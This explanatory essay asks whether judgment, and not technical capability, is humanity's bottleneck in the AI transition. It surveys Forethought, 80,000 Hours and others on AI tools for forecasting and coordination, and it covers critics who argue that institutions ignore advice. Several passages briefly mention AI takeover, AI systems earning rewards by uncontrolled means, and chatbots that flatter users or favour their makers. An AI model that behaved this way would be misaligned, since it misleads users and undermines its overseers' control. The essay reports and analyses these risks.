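# Is wisdom, rather than capability, humanity's bottleneck in the AI transition?

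## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The AI transition is the period, now under way, in which artificial intelligence takes over a growing share of the thinking that only people used to do, including the research that produces better AI. Many who study it believe it could bring great prosperity or irreversible catastrophe, and they disagree about what would most improve the odds. A common answer is to learn to build systems that reliably do what their makers want. Other researchers think people will soon have more technical power than they know how to use well, and that what they will lack is judgment. They add that AI may be the best remedy, because it could also help people make better decisions.

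### The argument in four steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI raises the stakes of human decisions and shortens the time people have to make them.
2. Most of the ways in which the transition could go badly begin with an error of judgment or a failure of coordination.
3. AI tools can improve both judgment and coordination.
4. So work on such tools buys an unusually large amount of safety for the effort it takes.

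The claim about stakes and speed rests on forecasts of how fast AI will change the world. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects that AI could squeeze a century of progress into a decade, leaving months for choices that once took years. In the talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the head of Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, suggests a shorter timeline, with perhaps six to twelve months between AI that speeds up AI research and AI far beyond any human. Haste matters more when people can't learn from their mistakes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) points out that risks that could permanently destroy humanity's potential allow no second chance, so people must rely on foresight instead of trial and error.

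The argument relies more on the claim that most disasters would be mistakes. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins by observing that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, they will have failed at working out what was true, steering their institutions or acting together. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden attributes most of the risk that AI takes control from people to "unforced errors", which are harmful decisions that the decision-makers would have avoided had they understood the consequences. He makes an informed guess, without measurements, that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people's beliefs about it were reasonable and well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often the events happen.

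Such an error nearly happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American leaders drew up plans to invade Cuba on the assumption that Soviet forces would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Ord recounts that they did not know the island held more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons, meant to destroy an invasion fleet before it could land. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion, he would probably have started a nuclear war he did not want.

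Coordination can fail even when everyone understands the danger. Two AI companies may each know that a slower pace would be safer for both, and each may still hurry because it cannot trust the other to slow down. More insight would not help them, though a reliable way to check each other's promises might. It matters how much of the danger comes from ignorance and how much from failed coordination, because a tool that cures ignorance would not stop a race between well-informed rivals. Some of the danger has neither cause. *'AI for societal uplift'* concedes that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from AI for the sake of medical advances that might arrive in time to save their families.

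The tools in the third premise fall into two groups. AI for epistemics means AI tools that help people find out what is true and what is likely to happen, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and decision aids. Coordination tools help parties negotiate, verify and keep agreements. For example, an automated negotiator might search thousands of possible deals for one that every side prefers to no deal. A monitoring system might confirm that a rival is keeping to a treaty without exposing the rival's other secrets. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also describes a third group, tools for particular dangers, such as AI that automates safety research or detects new pathogens. These may be valuable too, but the argument about judgment does not depend on them.

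Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Unusually large" is a comparison, and the premises don't rule out that some other kind of work would do more. The conclusion also requires the tools to arrive before the decisions they could improve. Forethought argues that a speed-up of a few months could be enough, if it makes a safeguard appear before the matching dangerous ability instead of after it. Finally, the people who hold power must use the tools' output, and many critics attack this assumption.

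Researchers who study how institutions handle evidence, notably Carol Weiss, distinguish three kinds of "use." Suppose an AI system forecasts a high chance of serious accidents from a new model. Instrumental use shapes a specific decision, as when a regulator delays the model's release because of the forecast. Conceptual use changes how people see a problem over time, as when officials take no action this year but, after several such forecasts, begin to treat AI accidents as a normal subject for planning. Symbolic use justifies a decision already made, as when a minister who has decided on a delay then cites the forecast in a speech. Researchers who count changed decisions will find instrumental use but miss conceptual use, and they can easily mistake symbolic use for influence.

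### Judgment, capability and alignment

Judgment, also called wisdom in this debate, is the ability to see what matters, foresee consequences, weigh values and choose well, alone or as a group. The definition is deliberately broad. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve because the goals share no common scale, nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, or the situation resembles nothing that came before. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb that suggest an answer, and others help a person decide which rule to trust when the rules conflict. For example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. This is wise because she recognises the limits of her own knowledge. A test with an answer key can therefore measure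 only part of judgment, and a good forecasting score is weaker evidence of judgment than it may seem.

Capability is the technical power to bring about results, good or bad. Finnveden similarly distinguishes understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) from building new technology (coding, AI research, biotechnology and robots). He gives reasons to expect different methods to work for each. People who build technology usually learn quickly whether it works, can often model it with precise mathematics, and can divide the job among specialists. People who advise on strategy have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias, and may wait years to learn whether their advice was right. Finnveden grants exceptions to all of these differences. The distinction is also imperfect because good foresight is itself a form of power. 80,000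 Hours warns that better forecasting systems might make AI better at planning, including planning that could disempower people.

Technical alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment and good judgment can each exist without the other. An aligned system would carry out a foolish instruction as faithfully as a wise one. A government with excellent judgment might see exactly how dangerous a system is and still have no method for making it safe. Its only good option would then be to not build the system and to stop others from building it.

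### An older worry about power and wisdom

The idea that power has outgrown wisdom is at least a century old. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, answered a hopeful essay by J. B. S. Haldane with the warning that science helps those in power achieve their purposes without improving those purposes. He did not think the main shortage was intelligence. He thought fully rational people would find that their interests mostly coincide, but that rivalry between groups distorts what people take their interests to be, and only "kindly impulses" correct for it. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, traced many modern dangers to a species that had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". He listed consideration and foresight as the missing qualities, which sound more like things a person could learn than Russell's kindly impulses do. Sagan rejected any retreat from science,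 since it produces both the threats and the means of averting them. He thought institutions and behaviour might have to change, and he also wanted settlements on other worlds so that no single catastrophe could reach everyone.

Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher at University College London, blamed the universities. In *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (2007), the second edition of a 1984 book, he defined wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others, and called for academic work to aim at that instead of at knowledge alone. Macdonald (2009), in *Nicholas Maxwell in Context*, quotes his explanation that wisdom had become urgent because, before modern science, people who lacked it also lacked the power to do much damage. Maxwell (2012), in *The Menace of Science without Civilization*, restated his case, arguing that people have known since the seventeenth century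 how to learn about the universe but have never worked out how to learn to build a good world. Ord applied the idea to existential risk and described the missing qualities as maturity, coordination and foresight. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and expected it to rise in later centuries if power continued to outgrow wisdom. Ord did not treat judgment and alignment as rivals, and in the same chapter he urged people to learn how to align AI before it becomes more powerful than they are.

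The AI version adds the idea that the technology might supply the missing judgment. Maxwell had looked to universities for it, and Ord to better institutions and a moral revolution. Russell did consider a technical cure for human failings. He imagined physiologists discovering a substance that fills people with benevolence and injecting it into all the world's rulers on a single day. But the physiologists would have to take it themselves first, he wrote, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. AI advice could have the same circular problem if the leaders who most need it are the least inclined to ask for it. However, a ruler who sees no benefit in becoming kinder can easily see the benefit of a better forecast, so tools for judgment should find willing users where Russell's substance would not. But better forecasts serve bad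 purposes as well as good ones, and Russell thought that, without kindness, science only makes people "more cleverly diabolic". 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, a view of human motives that is more optimistic than Russell's but no better tested.

Whether AI could play this part depends on what it can do. By late 2026, the strongest systems often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their judgment seems less impressive. In a December 2025 revision of their article, Johnson and colleagues report that language models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and have trouble gauging their own abilities and the strength of their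 evidence. That assessment is a year old, and newer systems may do better.

### When judgment would be the bottleneck

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the factor where a given amount of effort would most raise the chance of a good outcome. It is not always the factor in shortest supply. Suppose, for example, that there are three factors: decision-makers recognise the risk (probability 0.5), they are free to act on it (0.4), and a working technical solution exists (0.6). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

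Suppose that a good outcome requires all three factors and that they are independent of one another. The probabilities then multiply:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

If better advice raises recognition from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of success rises from 0.12 to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216, an increase of 80%. Freedom to act is the lowest of the three factors, and raising it by the same amount helps slightly more. An extra 0.1 of freedom adds 0.03 to the chance of success, while an extra 0.1 of recognition adds 0.024. But the bottleneck also depends on how much effort it takes to raise each factor. If the same budget could raise either recognition by 0.4 or freedom by 0.1, the chance of success would be 0.216 with the first and 0.15 with the second, so recognition would be the bottleneck even though it is not the lowest factor.

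Now suppose that only the weakest factor counts. The chance of success is then 0.4, the figure for freedom to act, and raising recognition to 0.9 doesn't change it. This can happen if, whenever leaders are free to act, they also see the risk and have a technical solution available. The extra recognition then occurs only where leaders aren't free to act.

Judgment and technical work might also be substitutes. *‘AI for societal uplift’* raises the possibility that a society with good enough judgment could sidestep the alignment problem for as long as it needed to, presumably by declining to build what it could not control. A dependable technical solution, for its part, might protect people whose leaders were careless. Say that good judgment has a 0.2 chance of being enough alone and a technical solution a 0.6 chance, again independently. Things go badly only if both fail, so the chance of success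 is:

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68

Raising judgment from 0.2 to 0.4 gives 0.76, while adding the same 0.2 to the technical side gives 0.84. With substitutes, a given improvement helps more on the stronger route, the reverse of what happens when the factors multiply.

Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the bottleneck. The real situation is probably a mixture. A safety method that slows a product down needs a company that will accept the delay, so its value multiplies with the company's judgment. A method that also improves the product will spread even if the company's judgment is poor.

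Advocates of AI for judgment hold that people would avoid most disasters if they could see them coming and act together, and that AI can help with both. Institutional critics reply that governments and companies seldom act on better advice, and that AI developers race because of incentives they already understand. A third group holds that technical alignment is the first bottleneck, because nobody has a method for controlling AI and good advice cannot replace one. These groups disagree partly about whether governments have ever changed course because of foresight (organised work on possible futures, meant to inform present policy), technology assessment (expert study of a technology's likely effects, usually for a legislature) or crowd forecasting (the combination of many people's probability estimates into one). They also disagree about whether officials revise their views when they see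 good evidence, whether developers race from ignorance or from incentives, and how good AI judgment is. Another issue is the novice-expert problem, which is that non-experts struggle to tell which expert to trust because they lack the expertise themselves. It applies to an AI adviser as much as to a human one. Finally, the groups disagree about whether analysis can reduce risk even when it never persuades a leader.

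## The case that better judgment would reduce AI risk most

The advocates' argument depends above all on the claim that most AI disasters would be mistakes. Finnveden supports this claim in an essay for Forethought by arguing that very few powerful people want AI to take control from humans, and that many underestimate the chance that it will. If he is right, these people already have the motive and the power to prevent a takeover, and mainly lack an accurate picture of the danger. Likewise, he argues that almost no powerful person wants human extinction, and he strongly suspects that the others could stop the few who do.

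One objection is that a company or country racing a rival might hurry even though it understands the danger. Finnveden replies that a government that saw a significant chance of AI takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between countries, but he is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. Critics who blame incentives reject the claim that rivals would stop once they recognized the danger.

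His estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover suggests that better judgment could reduce the risk a lot, but it doesn't show how much a given effort to improve judgment would help. Suppose the probability is 20%, and that it would be 9% in a world where everyone judged the risk accurately (both figures are invented). Removing all the error would then lower the risk by 11 percentage points. Tools that corrected a tenth of the error might lower it by about one point, or by almost nothing if the remaining error still allowed the worst decisions. Even 11 points may be too many, because a world in which people judge AI accurately probably differs from ours in other ways. For example, the evidence of danger may be clearer there, or AI may develop more slowly, and either would lower the risk without better tools.

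### Why start now

One objection to working on judgment now is that later AI systems will be better at it. In his earlier essay *Project ideas*, Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments against working today on questions such as how countries could coordinate during very fast AI progress. He replies that nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse such problems before it can cause them. He also worries that people whose judgment has become bad enough may no longer be able to recognise and adopt something better.

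Finnveden later gave several reasons to think early choices will persist. He argues that people often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly, but that people with poor methods can't easily tell which new method is better. They therefore tend to keep judging poorly, while people with good judgment tend to improve it.

Another reason is that people may agree on a method more easily before they know its results. Two political parties that disagree about whether to restrict AI might each expect a new forecasting system to support their position, because each believes it is right. Both might therefore agree to fund the system and respect its results. Once the results contradict one party's position, that party has a motive to attack the system. Finnveden compares the early period to a veil of ignorance, the philosophical idea of choosing rules before knowing whom they will favour.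 He admits that people who already distrust a similar method may guess the new one's results and oppose it from the start.

He would like governments to take the opportunity to set up a non-partisan agency that either uses AI to inform decisions or checks whether other agencies use it honestly. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress created in the 1970s to rely less on the president's budget staff. He thinks the office has been fairly successful, though he admits he has read only its Wikipedia page and a survey of economists.

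Companies might also choose to steadily improve their AI systems as forecasters and strategic analysts and share the results with other institutions, or to use the systems almost entirely for technical research. Finnveden can imagine both futures, but notes that this may only reflect his ignorance. He considers all these reasons weaker than his case that good judgment matters.

### Understanding ahead of building

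Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that the world would be safer if AI became good at understanding before it became good at building. Better understanding might prevent some of the accidents and misuse that new technology can bring. Ordinary AI development probably favors building, because it is far easier to reward AI for making a technology that works than for correctly forecasting that its release would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of Elicit, also worries that developers who train AI on multi-step tasks can easily end up rewarding whatever is simple to score, and that a system may earn a good score by means they did not control.

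Finnveden therefore looks for work that supplies the missing feedback. AI systems could write thousands of questions about tomorrow's news, other systems could answer them, and a third group could mark the answers the next day. Questions about the next one to twelve months would produce less data, but enough to discover which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. Longer forecasts would produce almost no results to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning itself, using what they had learned from the shorter ones. Researchers could also train a model only on old documents and ask it about events that have since happened. This is hard because websites often update old articles and so leak the answers.

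He also wants experiments on human readers. A team could try to make AI advisers subtly misleading and see whether the people they advise notice. He thinks this should start soon because researchers can test an AI system on past events later, but they can't easily find people who don't know what happened.

Finnveden advises against spending this kind of effort on useful work that AI companies will do anyway with far more money, such as making systems better at long tasks or at learning from artificial data. He also prefers methods that improve as computing power grows over methods that depend on human experts writing down what they know, because AI researchers have repeatedly seen the first kind work better.

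### A head start of a few months

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these ideas into a plan in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They describe three kinds of tools, one for each step in dealing with a danger. Epistemic tools are meant to help people see the danger and think of a response. Coordination tools are meant to help them agree on the response, and tools for particular dangers, such as those that strengthen information security, are meant to help them carry it out.

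The plan depends on timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody could bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Outside effort might speed up the most profitable or fashionable tools by only weeks or months. But when AI improves quickly, its abilities can change greatly in a few months, so even a small speedup can change which ability arrives first.

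Suppose AI will be able to help someone design a dangerous virus in month 20, and a system for catching orders of dangerous DNA will be ready in month 22. The world is then exposed for two months, and finishing the screening system three months sooner would remove that exposure. If the system were due in month 32, the same effort would shorten the exposure from a year to nine months, which is worthwhile but much less impressive than removing it. If the system were going to arrive before the danger anyway, the effort would gain little. The argument is strongest when a danger and its remedy are due at nearly the same time, and nobody knows how often that happens.

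Tools for judgment fit this pattern less well than screening does. A better forecasting system doesn't correspond to any single dangerous ability. It has to be ready and trusted before people make certain decisions, and they may not know in advance when those decisions will come.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give four ways to speed up the arrival of a tool, such as one that warns officials when they are about to make a serious mistake.

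1. Its makers could improve the data, by collecting examples of past mistakes and writing a test that scores how well a system spots new ones. A good test allows fast automatic training, and it also gives other developers a target.
2. They could build software around an existing model, so that it searches for evidence and checks its own answers. The next model may make this software useless, but the gain could still matter if it came at a critical time.
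3. They could persuade AI companies or governments to devote computing power to the tool. This will matter more as AI does more of the research, because computing power will then determine how fast each project advances.
4. They could remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, for instance with a simpler interface, a trusted brand or better protection of secrets.

A small team can do most of this without anyone's permission. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) consider this a large advantage over trying to delay dangerous technology. They explain that if one developer abandons a profitable invention, another will probably take it up, so a delay requires nearly everyone to agree, whereas one group can speed something up alone. Attempts to slow others down also make enemies, while most people welcome a useful tool. This advantage covers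 only part of the job, because a team can build a warning system alone but can't make officials read the warnings.

Developing these tools faster might also speed up AI, which would leave less time to prepare. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect is tiny for something like a negotiation tool, which might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from more central AI research. The concern is greater for automated research, because methods that speed up safety work may speed up everything else. In that case they would compare the benefit of having the tool early with the benefit of the extra time, and they don't claim that having the tool early is always better.

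They conclude that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus now, and that the right share could later exceed half. They argue that the field is neglected, that its tools could direct far more thinking than human researchers can do, and that many people can work on it in parallel, whereas political campaigners compete for a few points of influence. Raymond Douglas, in *'AI for societal uplift'*, went further and suggested that better collective reasoning and coordination might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment.

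The 30% figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it covers all three families of tools. A person who thinks alignment is the bottleneck could fully follow the advice by automating alignment research, without working on forecasting systems. So the figure supports work on useful AI tools in general more than it supports the claim that judgment is the bottleneck. The article did persuade at least one reader, who describes in *Expanding EA's AI builder community* having read it several times and now working full time on finding people who can build such tools.

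### Wise AI advisers

Stuhlmüller doesn't know whether AI will make people wise enough fast enough. He wants the ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than the ability to change or destroy it. He thinks the tools for this don't require superintelligence, and that people could build many of them with the AI of 2025. Some would help the best thinkers do better than any human can today. One example is a system that explores an enormous tree of possible political events and responses, much as game-playing AI explores moves. Other tools would help everyone reason a little better. A browser extension might add missing context to any claim on any website, and a public scoreboard might show which chatbots flatter their users or favour the companies that made them.

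The two kinds of tools would reduce risk in different ways. If a few leaders in companies and governments will make the decisive choices, giving them a better adviser could be enough. But if those leaders will act only under public pressure, millions of people must also understand the danger. Stuhlmüller doesn't choose between these possibilities, but he suggests that persuading people to adopt the tools may be the most important job, and harder than building them.

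In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber predicts that listening to AI advisers could avert catastrophe if three conditions hold. People must trust their advisers. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods and avoiding self-deception. They must also share enough of these methods that one person can trust the reasoning of another person's adviser. If an uncontrolled acceleration of AI really is dangerous, everyone would then hear this from their advisers and could act on it together.

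The third condition is that each side knows the other has reached the same conclusion, and respects the method it used. Suppose that advisers in Washington and Beijing both conclude that a race is too dangerous. Neither government will slow down on that basis alone, because each still fears that the other will continue. Goldhaber imagines governments using this shared understanding, together with advice on verification hardware and institutions, to replace competition with an agreement. He also expects that when members of the public learn that almost everyone else has privately come to oppose a race, they will speak up and the race will stop.

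The weakest step in both stories is the one from shared understanding to stopping. Two governments can agree about the facts and still want different things, and a company can continue in secret after the public has turned against it. Verification would help, but then much of the credit would belong to verification rather than the advice.

Goldhaber does not claim that wise advisers would recommend a halt. He insists that nobody should build them to promote a particular policy, because that would destroy the trust everything else depends on. He also has doubts about the advisers themselves. They might tell people what they already believe, or reflect the interests of AI companies, which have a reason to play down catastrophic risks. Many products will be marketed as truthful, and people may be unable to tell which ones are, or whether a piece of advice is wise. People might gradually hand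 over their decisions to the advisers. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than clever ones.

### What people have built and funded

By late 2026 the field had money, projects and early designs, all on a modest scale. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects in coordination and epistemics. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, which closed in February 2026, offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million for forecasting systems and for tools that check facts or analyse arguments.

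The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human thought, supports smaller projects. Its *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* includes a group of truth-seeking projects chosen with FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists earlier winners, including Hydrangea, which labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, and Norma, which identifies the moral values behind political claims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, funds a related project at LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. The project tracks where web data comes from and how far to trust it, so that a model can separate fact from opinion.

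In June 2026 the Future of Life Foundation's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announced a competition, with about $200,000 set aside, for AI methods that help people investigate three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The first question shows how difficult this work can be. It had already been the subject of a $100,000 debate in 2024, with 15 hours of argument, and two expert judges decided firmly that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. But six people who applied formal probability to the same evidence reached answers that differed by 23 orders of magnitude, so putting numbers on the argument did not settle it. The organisers want tools that record each claim, its source and the objections to it, so that later investigators can find where such analyses disagree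 and build on earlier work.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 possible tools. Forethought hopes to encourage people to build them, but calls them early sketches and says the real tools could look quite different. One would show how reliable a public figure's past statements on a subject have been. Another would run in the background and warn people before they did something they might regret. A third would introduce strangers who could usefully work together. In its 2026 *Design sketches* on strategic awareness, Forethought imagines forecasts that are as easy to obtain as search results and as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. In a podcast about these plans, Forethought calls the larger goal a "Sensible Revolution", in which separate tools become a background service that makes a whole civilisation's decisions less bad.

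Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains why so many of these plans have not been carried out. By 2026 existing models were good enough for many useful tools, which had not been true a couple of years earlier, but nobody had made a serious effort to build them. Building them is also becoming easier. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes significant products made in short programming events, and suggests that checking every sentence of a document, or every news article, is now realistic. As AI takes over development, Forethought expects the scarce resources to be computing power, users' trust, and reliable ways to tell whether a tool is good.

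So far these programmes have produced grants, prizes and prototypes. The announcements give no example of a tool changing an important decision about AI, which would be a better measure of success. The advocates are also a small circle. The Future of Life Foundation has supported Cotton-Barratt's work and used to employ Goldhaber. Stuhlmüller, who runs a company that sells research tools, helped with the foundation's competition. The advocates comment on one another's drafts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be, though these ties don't make them wrong.

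### Would the market build these tools anyway?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt take seriously the objection that, if better judgment is valuable, companies should want to sell it. They distinguish several versions. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A charity that builds a tool may only displace a company that would have built the same one. Automation may soon make today's work trivial to repeat, and new kinds of AI may make it irrelevant, just as modern neural networks made earlier translation software irrelevant.

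Their main answer is that markets take time. If companies need a year or two to fill a gap, a charity that fills it now gains that time, which could include the most dangerous period. They also advise choosing work that markets reward poorly or that automation will speed up least, such as experiments with human participants. A successful demonstration can even encourage companies to enter the market by showing them that a product would sell.

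The objection is much stronger for some tools than for others. Forecasting has obvious buyers and anyone can check the results, so Forethought expects that investors probably want to fund it already. Outside money may add little there. Companies have also built AI research assistants without charitable funding, but FLF points out that these mostly produce answers for one user rather than a shared body of knowledge that survives hostile criticism and that others can extend. Companies have even less reason to build tools that embarrass powerful customers or AI developers. In 2025, Stuhlmüller was surprised that so few people had tested whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI, its maker.

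These replies preserve the case for deliberate work but narrow it. Forecasting may need the least charitable funding because it is the easiest tool to explain and measure. The neglected tools tend to be those whose quality is hardest to prove.

### The internet made the same promise

The internet made knowledge much easier to get, but it also spread rumours, scams and political hatred, and few people would say that governments now decide more wisely because of it. Yet someone who heard in 1980 about both the internet and the chatbots of the 2020s might have expected the internet to do more for collective judgment, because it would let almost anyone look up almost anything and discuss it with almost anyone else.

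A common explanation for what went wrong with the internet is that businesses learned what to optimise. Many early online communities cooperated surprisingly well. Later, social networks funded by advertising learned from their measurements that anger kept people on their sites. AI could go wrong in the same way. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will teach it to flatter them, and users who enjoy the flattery will not complain that it has harmed their judgment.

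The advocates don't claim that AI will improve judgment by itself. In a 2026 essay, Forethought says AI could make judgment better or worse, and devotes more space to the dangers than to the benefits. Some of the damage could happen without anyone intending it. The world may change too fast for even the best tools to explain. AI may produce huge amounts of plausible but false text on subjects where it is hard to check, and convincing fake video may make people doubt genuine evidence. People who let AI think for them may lose the habit of thinking for themselves, or withdraw into private worlds where AI selects everything they see. Governments and companies could also do deliberate damage by using AI to tailor propaganda to each reader, discredit the institutions that would expose them, or watch for people whose thinking displeases them.

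Forethought also gives reasons to expect a more extreme result than the internet produced, for better or worse. Scientific progress has often supported more progress, and cults keep their members by cutting them off from outsiders who might correct them. In the past, such self-reinforcing processes slowed down, partly because people had to do all the work. A propagandist needed helpers, and fewer people would help as the lies got worse, but AI can replace those helpers. People also adapt to new kinds of deception, but AI changes the deception much faster than they adapt. AI systems learn partly from text that earlier systems wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Forethought allows that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement.

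This account strengthens the case for early work, but it also implies that the work is more dangerous. Forethought fears that a mediocre or biased tool could win people's trust first and then keep it, partly by recommending itself over its rivals. A well-meaning project could do this as easily as a cynical one if its makers had no good way to check that the tool led people to the truth. Forethought argues that some tool will arrive first anyway, so careful people gain nothing by staying out. It recommends tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, and independent tests that smaller organisations can afford to run even if they can't afford to build the tools.

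The internet also gives some idea of how much such people can achieve. Volunteers built Wikipedia without advertising, and it became one of the most useful reference works in history. On the social network X, Community Notes adds context to misleading posts when users who normally disagree both find a note helpful. By October 2025, it had accepted its first note written by AI. Both projects began with a deliberate choice to reward accuracy or agreement over attention. They improved what millions of people read, but the rest of the internet still rewarded anger.

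## The objection that institutions seldom act on better advice

Advocates of AI for judgment want to improve the advice leaders get. Sceptics reply that governments and companies already have more good advice than they use. Sceptics can accept that AI could produce excellent forecasts and that most disasters begin with a mistake. But they think that when an institution makes such a mistake, someone inside it has often already given a correct warning.

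The idea is older than modern AI. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, noted that a rational organisation should collect information only if it is relevant and reliable enough to justify its cost, yet studies of real organisations found that they systematically gather more than they use and still ask for more. A summary on the management blog Eight to Late, *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), gives examples. Managers request reports and don't read them, or order new ones before they have used the last. Sometimes they make the choice first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. If organisations behave like this, they have no shortage of information that AI could relieve by making it easier to get.

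### How good advice gets lost

Advice can be accurate but answer the wrong question. James Newport directs the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to its clients' decisions, and previously led the British Treasury's team for the economic response to the war in Ukraine. His essay on why forecasts fail decision-makers is among the prizewinners in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026). He complains that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and far less time finding out what organisations need to know. He says senior officials often can't identify which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools have told him that their users want help finding the right questions more than probabilities.

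Even a forecast on an important subject may not give people a reason to act. *Request for Proposals*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may matter a lot, but most people would do nothing differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a government can use it to decide whether to introduce the tax.

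Advice also has to get past intermediaries. In Britain, senior officials and a minister's private office check papers before the minister sees them. Newport expects these officials to send back a bare percentage as too technical, and he has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. An official who wants the paper to get through might therefore replace the number with "probably". Coefficient Giving points out that readers then have to guess whether the word means 60% or 90%.

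People who write advice may never learn what happened to it. A former Canadian intelligence analyst said in parliamentary testimony (reproduced on openparliament.ca) that analysts didn't know who received their reports or whether the reports influenced policy. Analysts in that position can't tell which reports helped, so they can't learn to write more like them.

Other advice reaches the right person, who ignores it because acting on it would be against their own interests. Adam Siegel has sold forecasting systems to organisations since 2006, through his companies Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs. He has watched managers ignore very accurate forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. Managers welcomed a forecast that supported what they already wanted to do, and a forecast that didn't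 was "dead to them". The employees who made the forecasts then had little reason to continue. Using AI to make forecasts more accurate would not make it less embarrassing for managers to admit a mistake.

Feldman and March called the use of information in organisations highly symbolic. They suggested that people also gather information they don't use because they want to appear to decide rationally. A manager's superiors take a thick report as a sign of care, even if nobody has read it. Managers also know that others will judge their decisions with hindsight, so they try to cover every outcome in advance and collect more information than they can use. A leader who has already decided can cite the same report as justification. An agency might therefore buy an excellent AI forecasting system and mention it often in speeches, and the vendor would count the agency as a success, even though it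 made the same decisions as before.

Leaders sometimes have good reason to ignore advice, because much of it comes from people who want a particular result. Eight to Late quotes Feldman and March's warning that a decision-maker would be "curiously unwise to consider information as though it were innocent". AI could make this worse. If every side in a dispute can produce a polished analysis in an afternoon, leaders may stop trusting any of these analyses.

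But unused information isn't always wasted. Organisations collect much of it to watch for trouble, and a smoke alarm that stays silent for ten years may still have been worth buying. Feldman and March explained a pattern but did not measure how often good advice changes a decision. Newport and Siegel are very experienced, but they describe what they have seen rather than a representative sample.

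### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test of the objection because its supporters have had money and time. Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he argues that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without producing demonstrably better decisions. He contrasts this with the hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages and the roughly 200,000 lives he credits a malaria charity with saving. He thinks forecasters have a tool and are looking for a problem to solve with it. If forecasts were so valuable, he argues, funders would mostly pay people to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and software. He suspects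 the funding continues because forecasting is an enjoyable game that makes its players feel productive.

The $100 million is a rough total that Abramovitch took from a funder's grant lists. Newport corrected one part of it, noting that the Swift Centre had never received millions and earned most of its income from clients. When the essay appeared, the main funder, Coefficient Giving, was already withdrawing. It had announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025 according to one commenter. The closure doesn't show that Coefficient Giving had come to agree with Abramovitch, since it still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds.

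Newport accepts part of the criticism. He thinks forecasting has probably received too much money, and that funders misallocated most of it to platforms and research. Most officials he asks about the resulting reports laugh and say they have no time to read them. The team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted workshops, but he could not find funding for them. He still firmly rejects the conclusion that forecasting is useless. He says the Swift Centre has informed decisions at leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy, though he gives no details that would let outsiders check what changed.

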